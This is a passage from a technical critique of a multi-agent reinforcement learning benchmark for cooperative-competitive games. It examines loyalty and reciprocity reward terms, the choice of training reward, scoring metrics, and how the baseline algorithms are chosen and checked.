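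Suppose one member of this team stops working for a single step. Its payoff rises from 205.0 to 208.5, because the others still produce most of the output. But its bonus falls from 179 to 127, since its teammates earn less and it has no effort to refund. Its loyalty then stays at 0.9 for the next ten steps, which lowers its bonus by about 18 per step. In total, it loses about 230 in bonuses to gain 3.5 in payoff. A member who has been idle for a long time can't collect the full bonus by working for one step, since that raises its loyalty only to 0.1.

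A policy that always contributes 50 reaches full loyalty after ten steps and earns the maximum, so the game doesn't require an adaptive strategy. Pant and Yu conclude that policies with a fixed action can't exploit the bonus, which is true of fixed low effort but not of this policy.

In fact, the bonus is so large that it removes most of the dilemma. With loyalty held at θ, the equilibrium condition becomes

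4.375 · (1 + 0.8θ) · S^(−0.3) = 1 − 0.3θ

The total effort that satisfies this condition is already at the cap of 200 when loyalty is only 0.11. A team in the free-riding equilibrium has a loyalty of 0.68, so each member would gain by working harder even if it cared only about the current step. If three members work at the cap and the fourth has no loyalty, the fourth earns slightly more in the current step by staying idle. But a single exploratory step at full effort raises its loyalty to 0.1, which makes its best effort in the next step 46, so a learner that explores at all should stop staying idle. High effort in this game therefore mostly shows that an algorithm can follow a strong incentive.

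The published versions of loyalty differ in ways that affect how fast a learner sees the benefit:

- In their report on loyalty, Pant and Yu use the teammates' total payoff instead of the average, which triples the weight of that part in a team of four. They also treat loyalty as fixed.
- Coopetition-Gym's *LoyaltyTeam-v0* describes a gradual update. Loyalty starts near 0.5. It rises by 0.02 times the effort share (effort divided by the cap) if that share is at least half, and otherwise falls by 0.05 times the shortfall from half.

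Under the gradual rule, a team at full effort reaches full loyalty after 25 steps, and a team at the free-riding effort of 34.2 reaches it after 37. Loyalty then no longer distinguishes free-riders from full contributors, whereas the memory window would give free-riders a loyalty of 0.68 and full contributors a loyalty of 1.

The evidence for the strength of the bonus is thin. Pant and Yu calibrated the values 0.8 and 0.3 on the Apache project and then validated the model on the same project. They report 60 of 60 checklist points for that validation, while the benchmark paper reports 52 of 60 for the Apache game. They also report that when five members had different loyalty scores, equilibrium effort always rose strictly with loyalty. Their published formula can't produce this result, because members with different loyalties want different total efforts, so at most one of them can choose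 an effort between zero and the cap.

### Reciprocity as a response to change

The reciprocity games return to contributions with individual value and synergy, and add a term for how a partner's behaviour has changed. The signal is the partner's current contribution minus its own average over the last k steps:

s = aⱼ(now) − average of aⱼ over the last k steps

The usual value of k is 5, although one passage in the benchmark paper gives it as 1. With the default settings, Pant and Yu add this amount to player i's utility for each partner j:

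T · (1 + 0.6D) · D · tanh(s)

T is i's trust in j, and D is the weight that i puts on j's payoff. The rule counts D twice, so a player's reaction to a partner grows more than proportionally with its dependence on that partner. The rule also multiplies by T, so a player largely ignores the behaviour of a partner it distrusts.

Suppose trust is 0.8, D is 0.64 and the partner contributes 2 units more than its recent average. The term is then 0.8 × 1.384 × 0.64 × 0.964, or about 0.68. Two players with endowments of 100 each earn about 148 per step in the equilibrium of the basic payoff formula, so the term adds less than half a percent.

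The settings of the individual games don't change this much. With the parameters that Coopetition-Gym lists, full trust and the largest possible signal, the term has these maximum values per step:

| Game | Memory k | Largest reciprocity term |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dilemma | 5 | 0.65 |
| Gift exchange | 3 | 0.48 for the employer, 1.32 for the worker |
| Indirect reciprocity | 7 | 1.73, from three partners |
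| Graduated sanction | 10 | 1.51, from five partners |
| Apple App Store | 4 | 0.46 for Apple, 1.25 for major and 1.38 for small developers |

The tanh function again raises the problem of units. In their report on reciprocity, Pant and Yu give the example of a platform whose cooperation ranges from about 0.2, when it breaks developers' apps with little notice, to about 1.0, when it helps them adapt. A fall of 0.8 on that scale gives a response of −0.66. On the benchmark's usual scale of 0 to 100, a fall of only 5 gives −1.00 unless the software rescales contributions first.

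A larger problem is that the term punishes a drop in contributions but not constant free-riding, because it compares a partner's contribution with that partner's own recent average. Suppose a partner has long contributed 30 and then stops for good. With a memory of five steps, the deviations are −30, −24, −18, −12 and −6, then zero from the sixth step on. The response is close to −1 for five steps and then disappears, even though the partner still contributes nothing. A player who has never contributed produces the same zero signal as one who has always contributed everything.

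It also penalizes the wrong player. In the published formula, the term enters the utility of the player who observes the change and does not depend on that player's own contribution. When j cuts its contribution, the term lowers i's utility but not j's, and i gains nothing from the term by contributing less in return. A defector suffers only if the other player learns to respond, or if the fall in trust reduces the defector's own payoff. Trust is more promising because its signal can stay negative for as long as a partner contributes too little, provided that the trust baseline does not fall with the partner's contributions.

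Pant and Yu report that their model punished defection in all 15,625 parameter settings they tried. This is compatible with the calculation above, because a test that introduces a defection also creates a sudden drop. A test of steady free-riding would have to run longer than the memory window.

### Tit-for-tat, image scoring and graduated sanctions

The matcher in the joint project plays tit-for-tat, which is a strategy, whereas the reciprocity term is part of the utility. A tit-for-tat player responds to the level of its partner's last contribution, so if the partner keeps free-riding, the player does too, and the partner bears the loss from its own defection.

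Coopetition-Gym presents its two-player reciprocity game, *ReciprocalDilemma-v0*, as making tit-for-tat-like cooperation possible. An agent that observes earlier contributions can learn such a strategy even without the reciprocity term, so the term is not evidence that agents in these games will reciprocate. *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment* (2025) found that learning agents in a game designed to study reciprocity settled on collecting resources for themselves, even though they could have done better together.

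Tit-for-tat may also work less well with continuous contributions than in the classic prisoner's dilemma. The working paper *Super-Additive Cooperation* shows that repeated interaction does not reliably support the evolution of cooperation when actions vary continuously. A player can contribute slightly less than its partner each time, so cooperation can erode without any clear defection. This result concerns evolving populations and may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but it is a good reason to test strategies that reduce contributions slightly as well as those that stop contributing.

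Image scoring is a form of indirect reciprocity, in which someone other than the recipient repays a good deed. Each player has a public score that rises when it helps others and falls when it refuses. Players help those with high scores, so a free-rider loses help even from strangers. In the benchmark's indirect reciprocity game, four players can all see each other's contributions, but each chooses a single contribution for the whole group, so it can't help one partner and refuse another. The reciprocity term also contains no lasting score. It applies the two-player rule to each of the three partners and sums the results, so it again can't distinguish a habitual free-rider from a habitual contributor. Only the separate trust and reputation layers could distinguish them.

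Graduated sanctions start small and grow if a violation continues. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that they are common in communities that successfully manage shared resources such as fisheries. The benchmark's version has six players, a memory of ten steps and a gentler response, tanh(0.8s). According to Coopetition-Gym, the long memory lets sanctions escalate for repeated violations.

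The published formula makes them fade instead. If a player lowers its contribution from 30 to 29 and keeps it there, the deviation is −1 in the first step, −0.9 in the second and −0.1 in the tenth, so the response weakens from −0.66 to −0.08 and then vanishes. After a larger cut, the response stays near its maximum for most of the ten steps but doesn't grow. Falling trust weakens the response further. An escalating rule would have to compare contributions with a fixed standard, count violations and penalize the violator more each time.

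### Can the mechanisms be told apart?

For the reciprocity games, Pant and Yu combine the parts into one sum:

Utility = own payoff + partners' weighted payoffs + trust term + reciprocity term

They write that this brings together all four mechanisms in the suite, but it contains no loyalty term. Elsewhere in the paper they give a more general utility with a single slot for a trust, loyalty or reciprocity term, depending on the class. Under the published equations, no game therefore has all four mechanisms switched on. The reciprocity games come closest, with three:

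| Class | Partner weights | Trust | Loyalty | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Yes | No separate term, but the software tracks it | No | No |
| Trust | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Collective action | Yes | No separate term, but the software tracks it | Yes, except in team production | No |
| Reciprocity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The partner weights enter the reward only in the integrated setting. Trust can matter even in games that have no trust term. For instance, the partner hold-up game belongs to the interdependence class but ends early if the weaker partner's trust falls below 0.10.

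Researchers can record the four amounts in the sum at every step, so they can inspect each part separately, as Pant and Yu argue. But these records do not isolate each part's effect on behaviour, because the parts share variables. Raising D from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the weight on the partner's payoff and makes the reciprocity term 2.4 times as large. A fall in trust reduces both the trust-dependent payoff and the reciprocity term. Comparing the private reward with the integrated reward does not separate the effects either, because the integrated reward adds both the partner weights and the class's own mechanism.

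Comparing the classes with each other is even less informative, because they also differ in number of players, episode length and payoff formula. The reciprocity term is also very small. When trust is high, the trust lost through one full defection can reduce a payoff by about 20 units, while none of the reciprocity terms calculated above reaches 2 units. If one algorithm leads in the reciprocity games, it most likely handles the basic payoffs or trust better.

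A cleaner experiment would use 16 versions of one four-player game, one for each combination of the four mechanisms being on or off. Testing 16 algorithms on each version with seven seeds would take 1,792 runs, about a quarter of the number in the existing study's basic design. The researcher would first have to enlarge the reciprocity term, or variation between runs would probably hide its effect. In the versions without trust dynamics, trust should stay fixed at 1, because setting it to 0 would also switch off reciprocity.

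## Choosing the training reward and the score

The rules of a game determine each player's payoff, but the researcher still has to choose the reward that algorithms learn to increase and the score used to rank them after training. Pant and Yu rank algorithms by mean return per episode, but they don't state whether this return is the sum of the game's payoffs or of the training rewards.

### Three ways to build the reward

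With πᵢ for player i's payoff in one step and Dᵢⱼ for its weight on player j's payoff, the three reward settings are:

Private: Rᵢ = πᵢ

Integrated: Rᵢ = πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼ · πⱼ, summed over all partners j

Cooperative: Rᵢ = (π₁ + … + πₙ) / n

Suppose Samsung earns 150 and Sony 100 in one step of their game, with weights of 0.64 for Samsung and 0.86 for Sony:

| Reward setting | Samsung | Sony | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
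| Private | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Integrated | 150 + 0.64 × 100 = 214 | 100 + 0.86 × 150 = 229 | 443 |
| Cooperative | 125 | 125 | 250 |

Sony earns less than Samsung but gets the higher integrated reward, because it puts more weight on its partner's payoff. The integrated rewards add up to far more than the 250 the firms earned, because each payoff counts more than once.

The choice of reward can remove the dilemma. In the joint project, each extra unit that a firm contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.25 and raises its partner's by 0.75. The private reward therefore falls by 0.25, the integrated reward changes by −0.25 + 0.75D, which is positive once D exceeds 1/3, and the cooperative reward rises by 0.25. The cooperative reward thus turns the game into a purely cooperative task. Success in that task shows that an algorithm can coordinate, but is little evidence of how it handles temptation.

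In team production, even a tiny weight is enough. If each of the four members puts the weight D on every teammate's payoff, the equilibrium condition for total effort S becomes

4.375 · (1 + 3D) · S^(−0.3) = 1

The solution reaches the cap of 200 when D is 0.04, and full effort is the equilibrium for any larger weight. Pant and Yu report sustained contributions under the integrated reward in settings where "naive analysis predicts free-riding", and call this implicit cooperation. But in team production, the published formulas predict free-riding only under the private reward, so a researcher testing whether an algorithm can overcome free-riding there has to train it on that reward.

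### Fixed rules, changing reward

The benchmark relies on keeping the rules separate from the reward. The payoff functions, trust updates and conditions for ending an episode stay the same in all three settings, and only the learner's reward changes. If two algorithms swap ranks when the reward changes, and the swap is larger than the variation between runs, the change in reward must be the cause.

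Pant and Yu describe this separation as novel among benchmarks in the field. However, Guo and colleagues had already trained one algorithm in the same games on individual rewards, on a common reward and on mixtures of the two. In their mixtures, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward r and divides the rest equally among the others:

Uᵢ = s · rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ

In a two-player game with s = 2/3, an agent values its partner's reward half as much as its own, as it would with D = 0.5. This exchange only moves reward between agents, so the total stays the same, but the integrated reward multiplies the total by 1 + D(n − 1) when all the weights are equal. In the graduated sanction game, for which Coopetition-Gym lists six agents and a weight of 0.35, the factor is 2.75.

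Multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how well an algorithm learns, because settings that suit small rewards may be too aggressive for large ones. If a ranking changes between the private and the integrated reward, the cause could be concern for partners or the larger size of the rewards. Dividing the integrated reward by 1 + D(n − 1) would rule out reward size as the explanation.

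It is also unclear which terms belong to the game's rules and which to the training reward. Pant and Yu include the class's extra term, such as the loyalty bonus, in some of their formulas for the integrated reward but not in others. If the bonus is part of the reward only, agents with a private reward never receive it, and the loyalty game becomes ordinary team production for them. Pant and Yu assume this when they derive the free-riding equilibrium. Yet they also write that the payoffs themselves depend on trust, loyalty and reciprocity, which would make the bonus part of the rules. Coopetition-Gym's documentation page *team production* also includes a light penalty for severe free-riding that is missing from the published payoff formula.

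It would be cleaner to count everything a player receives under the rules as payoff, including bonuses and penalties. The reward setting would then determine only how much weight an agent gives the other players' payoffs.

### The same behaviour, different returns

Suppose two agents earn 100 each over an episode, and D is 0.5. Each agent's return is 100 under the private reward and 150 under the integrated reward, for the same behavior. If training on the integrated reward reduced their earnings to 80 each, each agent's integrated return would still be 120. A table of returns would then show a 20% improvement over private-reward training, even though payoffs had fallen by 20%.

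Comparisons within the integrated setting are safer, because every algorithm's return includes the same weights. They can still mislead when players depend on each other unequally. In the Samsung–Sony game, the two integrated rewards add up to 1.86 times Samsung's payoff plus 1.64 times Sony's. Payoffs of 150 for Samsung and 100 for Sony give a score of 443, while payoffs of 100 and 155 give only 440, even though the firms earn 5 more in total.

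### The "contribution of D"

This problem affects one of the study's main results. Pant and Yu measure how much of an algorithm's return comes from the partner weights:

contribution of D = (integrated return − private return) / integrated return

They report it for 287 combinations of algorithm and game. The median is 24.2% in the trust games, 29.2% in the reciprocity games, 30.9% in the interdependence games and 59.7% in the collective action games. They conclude that the partner weights matter most in the collective action games.

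If the returns are sums of rewards, much of this could be arithmetic. Suppose n agents earn P each, put the same weight D on one another, and behave identically in both settings. The private return is P and the integrated return is P · (1 + D(n − 1)), so the contribution is

D(n − 1) / (1 + D(n − 1))

For two agents with D = 0.5, this is 33%, although the weights did not affect what any agent did. When D = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/n. Pant and Yu report approximately this relationship between the contribution and the number of agents as a finding about the collective action games.

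If the returns are sums of payoffs, identical behaviour gives a contribution of zero, and the medians reflect real changes in what agents earn. The two readings of the same medians are far apart:

| Class | Median contribution | Rise in payoffs after integrated training, if returns are payoffs | Combined weight on partners, D(n − 1), that gives the median with no change in behaviour, if returns are rewards |
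|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 24.2% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Reciprocity | 29.2% | 41% | 0.41 |
| Interdependence | 30.9% | 45% | 0.45 |
| Collective action | 59.7% | 148% | 1.48 |

A combined weight of 1.48 is about 0.49 on each of three teammates, which is an ordinary value for this benchmark.

The loyalty bonus could inflate the figure further. A team at full effort and full loyalty earns 205 per member per step, plus a bonus of 179. If only the integrated reward includes the bonus, the formula puts the "contribution of D" at 47% even when every D is zero.

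### Are the stored returns payoffs or rewards?

The published evidence is mixed. Pant and Yu describe the measure as the part of the return "attributable to" the D terms, which makes literal sense only if the return contains those terms. The size of some returns also suggests that the rewards include them. In team production, four members can earn at most about 82,000 together over 100 steps under the published payoff formula, but an independent learner called ISAC has a mean return of 90,548 there under the integrated reward. That return must include something besides these payoffs. It could be the partners' weighted payoffs, or a bonus for high total contributions that Pant and Yu mention when describing the game but omit from the formula.

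The 148% rise for collective action would also be surprisingly large if it were a rise in payoffs. In team production, moving from the free-riding equilibrium to the best joint effort raises payoffs by only 27%. For three of the other four games in this class, Coopetition-Gym lists possible gains of about 20%, 40% and 100%. For the median rise to be 148%, many agents trained on a private reward would have to earn much less than free-riders.

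Other results fit better if the reported returns are payoffs rather than integrated rewards. In an experiment on learning rates, early returns were identical under all three reward settings, which is very unlikely with integrated rewards unless every weight was zero. In the reciprocity games, if returns were integrated rewards, unchanged behaviour would also give contributions of 33% to 64%, assuming equal payoffs and the weights that Coopetition-Gym lists. The reported median of 29.2% is below that range, so payoffs would have to be lower after integrated training in at least half of the combinations. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the returns are payoffs and rose modestly.

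Perhaps different parts of the study logged different quantities. A researcher could check each logging script by running two agents that always contribute half their endowment, once under the private reward and once under the integrated reward, with the same seed. The agents behave the same way under both rewards, so the script logs payoffs if the stored returns match, and rewards if the return is higher under the integrated reward.

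Conclusions about particular algorithms also depend on whether returns are payoffs or rewards. Four related algorithms (MAPPO, IPPO, IA2C and self-play PPO) have median contributions below 20%, and Pant and Yu infer that their policies are largely insensitive to partners' payoffs in the reward. The inference is fair if returns are payoffs. If returns are rewards, an insensitive algorithm would have a contribution of 33% in a two-player game with D = 0.5, and a contribution of 20% would mean that the algorithm's payoffs had fallen by about 17%.

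Five combinations, all in the trust games, have a negative contribution, and the most negative is MAPPO in the trust dilemma. If payoffs are positive and behaviour stays the same, adding a share of the partner's payoff can only increase a return. A lower integrated return therefore means that the agents earned less after integrated training, whichever quantity was stored. The 97% at the top of the reported range can't come from the added share alone either, because the formula for unchanged behaviour gives at most 83% with six agents.

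### Scores that stay comparable

Scoring every algorithm by payoffs, whatever reward it learned from, makes the scores comparable. The software therefore has to store each player's payoff at each step, separately from the training reward. Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* specifies 100 episodes by default and no discounting, so late payoffs count as much as early ones. It also records final trust, cooperation rates and episode lengths.

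The joint project shows how differently payoff-based scores can treat the same play:

| Pair | Payoffs over an episode | Total | Equality | Distance from equilibrium to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matchers | 1,500 and 1,500 | 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keeper and contributor | 1,750 and 750 | 2,500 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Keeper and matcher | 1,007.5 and 997.5 | 2,005 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| Two keepers | 1,000 and 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

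Total payoff measures how much the group produced. It is the best main score for most purposes, but it hides exploitation. The keeper and contributor come second in the table even though one of them earns less than it would by keeping everything. In games that can end early, total payoff works well when the early end is a failure but can mislead when it is a success. The trust dilemma stops when trust collapses, so the total rightly falls, whereas an average per step would hide the loss. According to Coopetition-Gym, however, the recovery race also stops when the players succeed. A pair that restores trust in 60 steps misses the payoffs from the other 90, so it could score below a pair that plays all 150 steps without succeeding, unless the game gives a large enough bonus for success.

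Each agent's own payoff shows who gained and who lost, but a ranking based on it alone favours exploiters. When players start with different resources, the payoff also reflects the seat as much as the policy. In the partner hold-up game, the strong partner has 120 units per step and the weak one has 80, so researchers should compare results for the same seat.

Equality answers how evenly the players share what they earn. A common measure is 1 minus the Gini coefficient:

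E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Pᵢ − Pⱼ| / (2n · ΣPᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is player i's total payoff, and E is 1 when all payoffs are equal. Two players who keep equal endowments reach this maximum even though both earn little, so E means little without the total payoff. In the partner hold-up game, E is only 0.90 if both players keep their endowments, because the endowments are unequal. Measuring each player's gain over its endowment would remove this difference, but gains can be negative, and the formula breaks down when their sum is close to zero. A low E also doesn't prove exploitation, because one player may have had more to contribute.

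Sustainability concerns whether cooperation lasts. One measure divides the group's payoff in the last quarter of the planned episode by its payoff in the first quarter, counting steps after a collapse as zero. A pair that ruins its trust halfway through gets a low value even if its total payoff is fairly high. But two keepers again get a perfect value because their payoffs never fall, and a pair that improves from terrible to mediocre gets an even higher one. Final trust is an alternative in the trust games, though it depends on the disputed update rules.

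The distance between reference points answers how much of the possible gain from cooperation the group achieved:

distance = (P − P_equilibrium) / (P_optimum − P_equilibrium)

P is the group's total payoff. In team production, a team that averages 190 per member covers 66% of the distance from the free-riding equilibrium at 161 to the optimum at 205. If the equilibrium payoff were calculated from Pant and Yu's printed equilibrium effort of 3.53, the same team would appear to cover 91%. The score becomes unstable when the equilibrium and optimum are close together. In the basic two-player game with synergy, they are less than half a unit apart, so a change of 1 in the average payoff moves the score by more than 200 percentage points.

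Simpler ratios avoid this instability but have other flaws. "Social efficiency", which Coopetition-Gym lists for *public goods*, is the actual welfare divided by the maximum and has no meaningful zero. If the best outcome is worth twice the equilibrium, as the documentation suggests for this game, a group in which nobody contributes has an efficiency of 50%. Pant and Yu's percentage gap, the difference from a reference policy's return divided by that return, has a zero but depends on how much players receive for doing nothing. Adding 100 to everyone's payoff shrinks every percentage gap, even though the difference in returns stays the same.

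The distance could even make some existing returns usable before anyone establishes what they include. If players are symmetric, earn the same and receive no extra bonus, the integrated reward is the payoff multiplied by 1 + D(n − 1). This factor cancels out if the researcher measures the learner and both reference policies in the same reward setting.

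## Choosing and checking the algorithms and baselines

Pant and Yu count 126 algorithms in their suite, but only 16 of them learn. The other 110 are fixed or computed policies used as baselines. Both groups need checking, because a poorly adapted algorithm or a wrong baseline can produce a ranking as easily as a real difference in learning.

| Family | Algorithms | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
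| Independent policy gradient | IPPO, IA2C, REINFORCE | Partners change slowly enough to count as part of the environment |
| Independent soft actor-critic | ISAC | Old experience stays useful although partners have changed |
| Training against copies | Self-play PPO, FCP | Present or past copies of an agent are good practice partners |
| Anticipating the partner's learning | LOLA | The agent knows how its partner learns |
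| MADDPG family | MADDPG, MATD3, M3DDPG, MASAC | The critic sees everyone's actions during training |
| Other centralised critics | MAPPO, MeanFieldAC | The critic sees all observations, or the partners' average action |
| Value mixing | VDN, QMIX | All agents share one reward and choose from a short list of actions |
| Counterfactual baseline | COMA | The same as for value mixing |

### One update from each family

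Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but only by a limited amount per update. Let A be the advantage, which is the return after an action minus the return that the critic expected. Let ρ be the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

where clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, the update gains nothing by raising it further. In the independent version, IPPO, each agent does this with its own observations and rewards. It discards its experience after each update, so it doesn't learn from partners who have long since changed, but it needs many episodes.

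Soft actor-critic adds a bonus of α · H to the reward, where H is the entropy (randomness) of the policy and α is a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The bonus keeps an agent trying different contributions instead of settling early on giving nothing. The algorithm also reuses stored experience, so it needs fewer episodes, but some of that experience was collected when the agent's partners were following earlier policies.

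In MADDPG, each agent i has a policy μᵢ without randomness and a critic Qᵢ that receives all observations and actions. The critic estimates how the agent's return would change if it contributed slightly more, and the policy's parameters θᵢ move in that direction:

change in θᵢ ∝ ∂Qᵢ/∂aᵢ · ∂μᵢ/∂θᵢ

MADDPG suits mixed-motive games without modification because each critic predicts its own agent's reward. Its variants each change one part of the method. MATD3 gives each agent two critics and uses the lower estimate, MASAC adds an entropy bonus, and M3DDPG trains each agent to expect the most harmful actions from the others.

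VDN and QMIX learn a value Qᵢ for each agent and combine these into one value for the team. VDN adds them up, while QMIX uses a more flexible function in which the team value never falls when any Qᵢ rises. Each agent can then independently pick the action with the highest Qᵢ, and the joint action will also have the highest team value. CleanMARL's *Monotonic Value Function Factorization* notes that QMIX works only with discrete actions.

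COMA measures how much one agent's action mattered by comparing it with the agent's other options while the partners' actions stay the same:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ σᵢ(a′ | oᵢ) · Q(s, (a′, a₋ᵢ))

The sum runs over all of agent i's possible actions a′, so the method needs a finite list of actions. Suppose a firm in the joint project contributes 0, 5 or 10 with equal probability, and its partner contributes 10. If Q is the two firms' total payoff in that round, the three options are worth 25, 27.5 and 30. Contributing 10 then has an advantage of 2.5, so the firm learns to contribute. If Q is the firm's own payoff, the options are worth 17.5, 16.25 and 15. Contributing 10 then has an advantage of −1.25, so the firm learns to keep its money.

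LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) takes into account that the partner will learn too. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂),

which is its return after the partner has taken a learning step of size η. An agent can thereby discover that a partner who suffers for defecting will learn to defect less. With η = 0, the method reduces to ordinary policy gradient. The anticipation also has no effect if both firms in the joint project always contribute a fixed amount, because an extra unit then costs the partner 0.25 whatever the other firm gives. It helps only if policies respond to earlier contributions.

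Pant and Yu classify LOLA as an independent learner, but their code evaluates the partner's policy with altered parameters. LOLA therefore uses information that the other independent learners lack.

### Team methods in games without a team

QMIX, VDN and COMA were built for teams with a shared reward. The private setting has none, and Pant and Yu do not say what these methods receive instead. If the code adds up the agents' private rewards, the methods maximize the group's total even in the private setting. In the joint project, an extra unit of contribution lowers the contributor's reward by 0.25 but raises the sum of rewards by 0.5, so the dilemma would disappear for QMIX but remain in full for IPPO. A fair comparison would either give every algorithm the same reward or report the team methods separately.

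The second mismatch is that contributions are continuous, but Pant and Yu describe QMIX, VDN and COMA as discrete-action algorithms. They do not report how many contribution levels these methods can choose from, or how the levels are spaced.

The spacing of contribution levels can affect the results. In the trust dilemma, under the rule that applies tanh to the raw difference, an agent builds almost full trust by contributing just above the baseline of 35. With five equally spaced levels, the lowest contribution above the baseline is 50, and with eleven it is 40. A coarse grid therefore prevents agents from contributing just enough to build trust and from undercutting their partners by small amounts. In the basic two-player game with synergy, five levels move the equilibrium from 22.9 to 25 and slightly raise the payoff, while eleven levels move it to 20 and slightly lower the payoff.

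Exploration probably matters more. Value-mixing methods usually explore by picking any contribution level at random, so they try high contributions from the start. A continuous policy mostly tries contributions close to its current one. This difference could explain part of why QMIX and COMA succeed in the interdependence and reciprocity games, but the published results can't separate it from the benefit of centralised training. A researcher could run QMIX with 5, 11, 21 and 101 levels and give IPPO the same levels. If QMIX no longer outperforms IPPO, its lead came from using discrete levels.

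### What the pool leaves out

Most of the sixteen algorithms were not designed for mixed motives. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method designed for them, called APC, which lets each agent fine others for defecting. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of a partner's actions would hurt the agent most. If the network gives the partner's chosen action an above-average probability, the agent treats the action as a defection and fines the partner in proportion. A full fine lowers the partner's reward by δ and the punisher's by c. If past fines have not reduced defections, the agent punishes less often.

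In their public goods game, five players can each put 1 unit into a pool that is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If the other four each fine a defector δ, the defector loses 4δ, so contributing is the better choice once δ exceeds 0.1. In the experiments, agents needed somewhat larger fines to cooperate fully. They did so at every tested cost c when δ was at least 0.3, but at δ = 0.2 only when c was 0.4 or less.

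Tang and colleagues also compared APC with LOLA and other methods in four grid-world games, with five runs each. In the Coin Game, where an agent can take coins that belong to its partner, LOLA reduced the taking and APC ended it. Removing APC's predictor network lowered its collective reward in this game from 24.6 to 0.01, but removing the adaptive frequency of punishment left it at 24.6. The adaptive frequency may still be useful, because it should reduce the cost of punishing, which these figures exclude.

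APC cannot play Coopetition-Gym's games unmodified, because agents there choose only a contribution and cannot fine a particular partner. Adding fines would change the rules, so every algorithm compared with APC would need the same option. Tang and colleagues gave their baselines a punishing action.

Pant and Yu acknowledge that their pool lacks model-based, transformer and graph-attention methods. This benchmark has a more important gap, which is the lack of methods that redistribute rewards or reward agents for influencing others. Memory is another gap, because they recommend the reciprocity games for policies with memory but describe their own networks as simple feed-forward ones. Coopetition-Gym's listed observations contain each agent's contribution and the current trust, but not a longer history. An agent without memory can therefore play tit-for-tat, but it can't calculate the five-step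 average that determines the reciprocity term.

### Default settings or equal tuning

Pant and Yu used the settings from each method's original paper where possible and kept them fixed across all games and seeds. This prevents researchers from tuning a favourite algorithm more carefully than the others, and it shows how each algorithm performs without tuning. But the defaults were chosen for very different tasks, and they vary between algorithms. For instance, MADDPG's critic has a learning rate of 0.001, while ISAC's has a rate of 0.0003. Returns in these games range from thousands to millions, so an algorithm can win because its defaults happen to work well with large rewards.

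An algorithm's name does not fully specify its implementation. According to Agents Lab's *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the original PyMARL code, which includes QMIX, VDN and COMA, gives all agents the same network parameters and starts that network with a recurrent layer, a form of memory. QMIX with separate networks and no memory is a different baseline, particularly in games where the players have different roles.

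Training length also matters. On the Apache game with private rewards, MADDPG and MATD3 had returns of about 210,000 after 600,000 steps and 643,000 after a million. They were still improving, so a ranking at either point partly reflects how fast each algorithm learns.

Equal tuning budgets would be fairer if the aim is to compare methods rather than defaults. A researcher could draw 20 random settings for each of the 16 algorithms and try each setting on one game per class with two seeds. That takes 2,560 runs, or about $1,000 at the study's average cost per run. The researcher would pick each algorithm's best setting by the same payoff-based score and run the comparison on new seeds. Equal numbers of trials still favour slow algorithms because they get more computing time. One M3DDPG run on the Apache game takes about 92 hours, so the researcher should also report computing time.

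Tuning one setting at a time is a weaker remedy. In a side experiment with a second action, called appropriation, IPPO stopped appropriating altogether. Pant and Yu raised its entropy bonus to 20 times the default, and most runs still collapsed to zero appropriation. They conclude that the collapse is a structural behaviour of IPPO, but the test rules out only one possible cause.

### Checking an implementation

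Pant and Yu ran the 16 learners, a random policy and tit-for-tat on all 20 games, for a total of 360 combinations. The code ran for 500 steps without an error in 351 of them. The other nine pair the mean-field algorithm with two-player games, which it is not suited to. This is a useful installation test, but it covers only five episodes of a typical game. For example, MADDPG passed on the Apache game but diverges there in longer training under two of the three reward settings.

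Such a test can miss some problems, as the results for LOLA show. Averaged over the trust games, LOLA and plain REINFORCE have the same mean return, 41,160, and the same standard deviation, 22,002. In the interdependence games, their means are 30,950 and 30,938. Small differences between two learners normally grow over a long training run, so an exact match suggests that LOLA's anticipation term did little or nothing in the trust games. Both algorithms could also have ended at the same extreme contributions, or someone could have copied a row of the table by mistake. The two programs are probably not identical, because LOLA averages 460,801 in the collective action games and REINFORCE averages 198,620.

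A short test would help settle this. With the same seed and η = 0, LOLA should make the same first update as an ordinary policy gradient learner, and with a larger η it should make a different one. The researcher should then apply a stricter test by trying to reproduce a known result, such as LOLA's tit-for-tat-like cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. OpenSpiel, a library of games and algorithms, reserves the top grade in its *Available algorithms* list for thoroughly tested code, which the developers in many cases checked against known values or published results.

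The independent learners need a similar check. Pant and Yu write that they ran ISAC, IPPO, IA2C and self-play PPO with the Stable-Baselines3 library. PettingZoo's *Stable-Baselines3 Tutorial* warns that this library is designed for a single agent. Coopetition-Gym's *API Reference* (2026) describes the action in each game as one list with an entry for every agent. If the code passes the game to the library in this form, a single network chooses every agent's contribution. ISAC would then be a central planner with no partner to exploit, and its strong results would not be evidence about independent learning.

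Pant and Yu describe a separate policy for each agent, and the code may well divide the game up before training. They also list ISAC among the algorithms with custom training code, which conflicts with their statement about the library. In a four-player game, an independent agent's network should output one contribution, not four, so inspecting the trained network would show whether the policies are separate.

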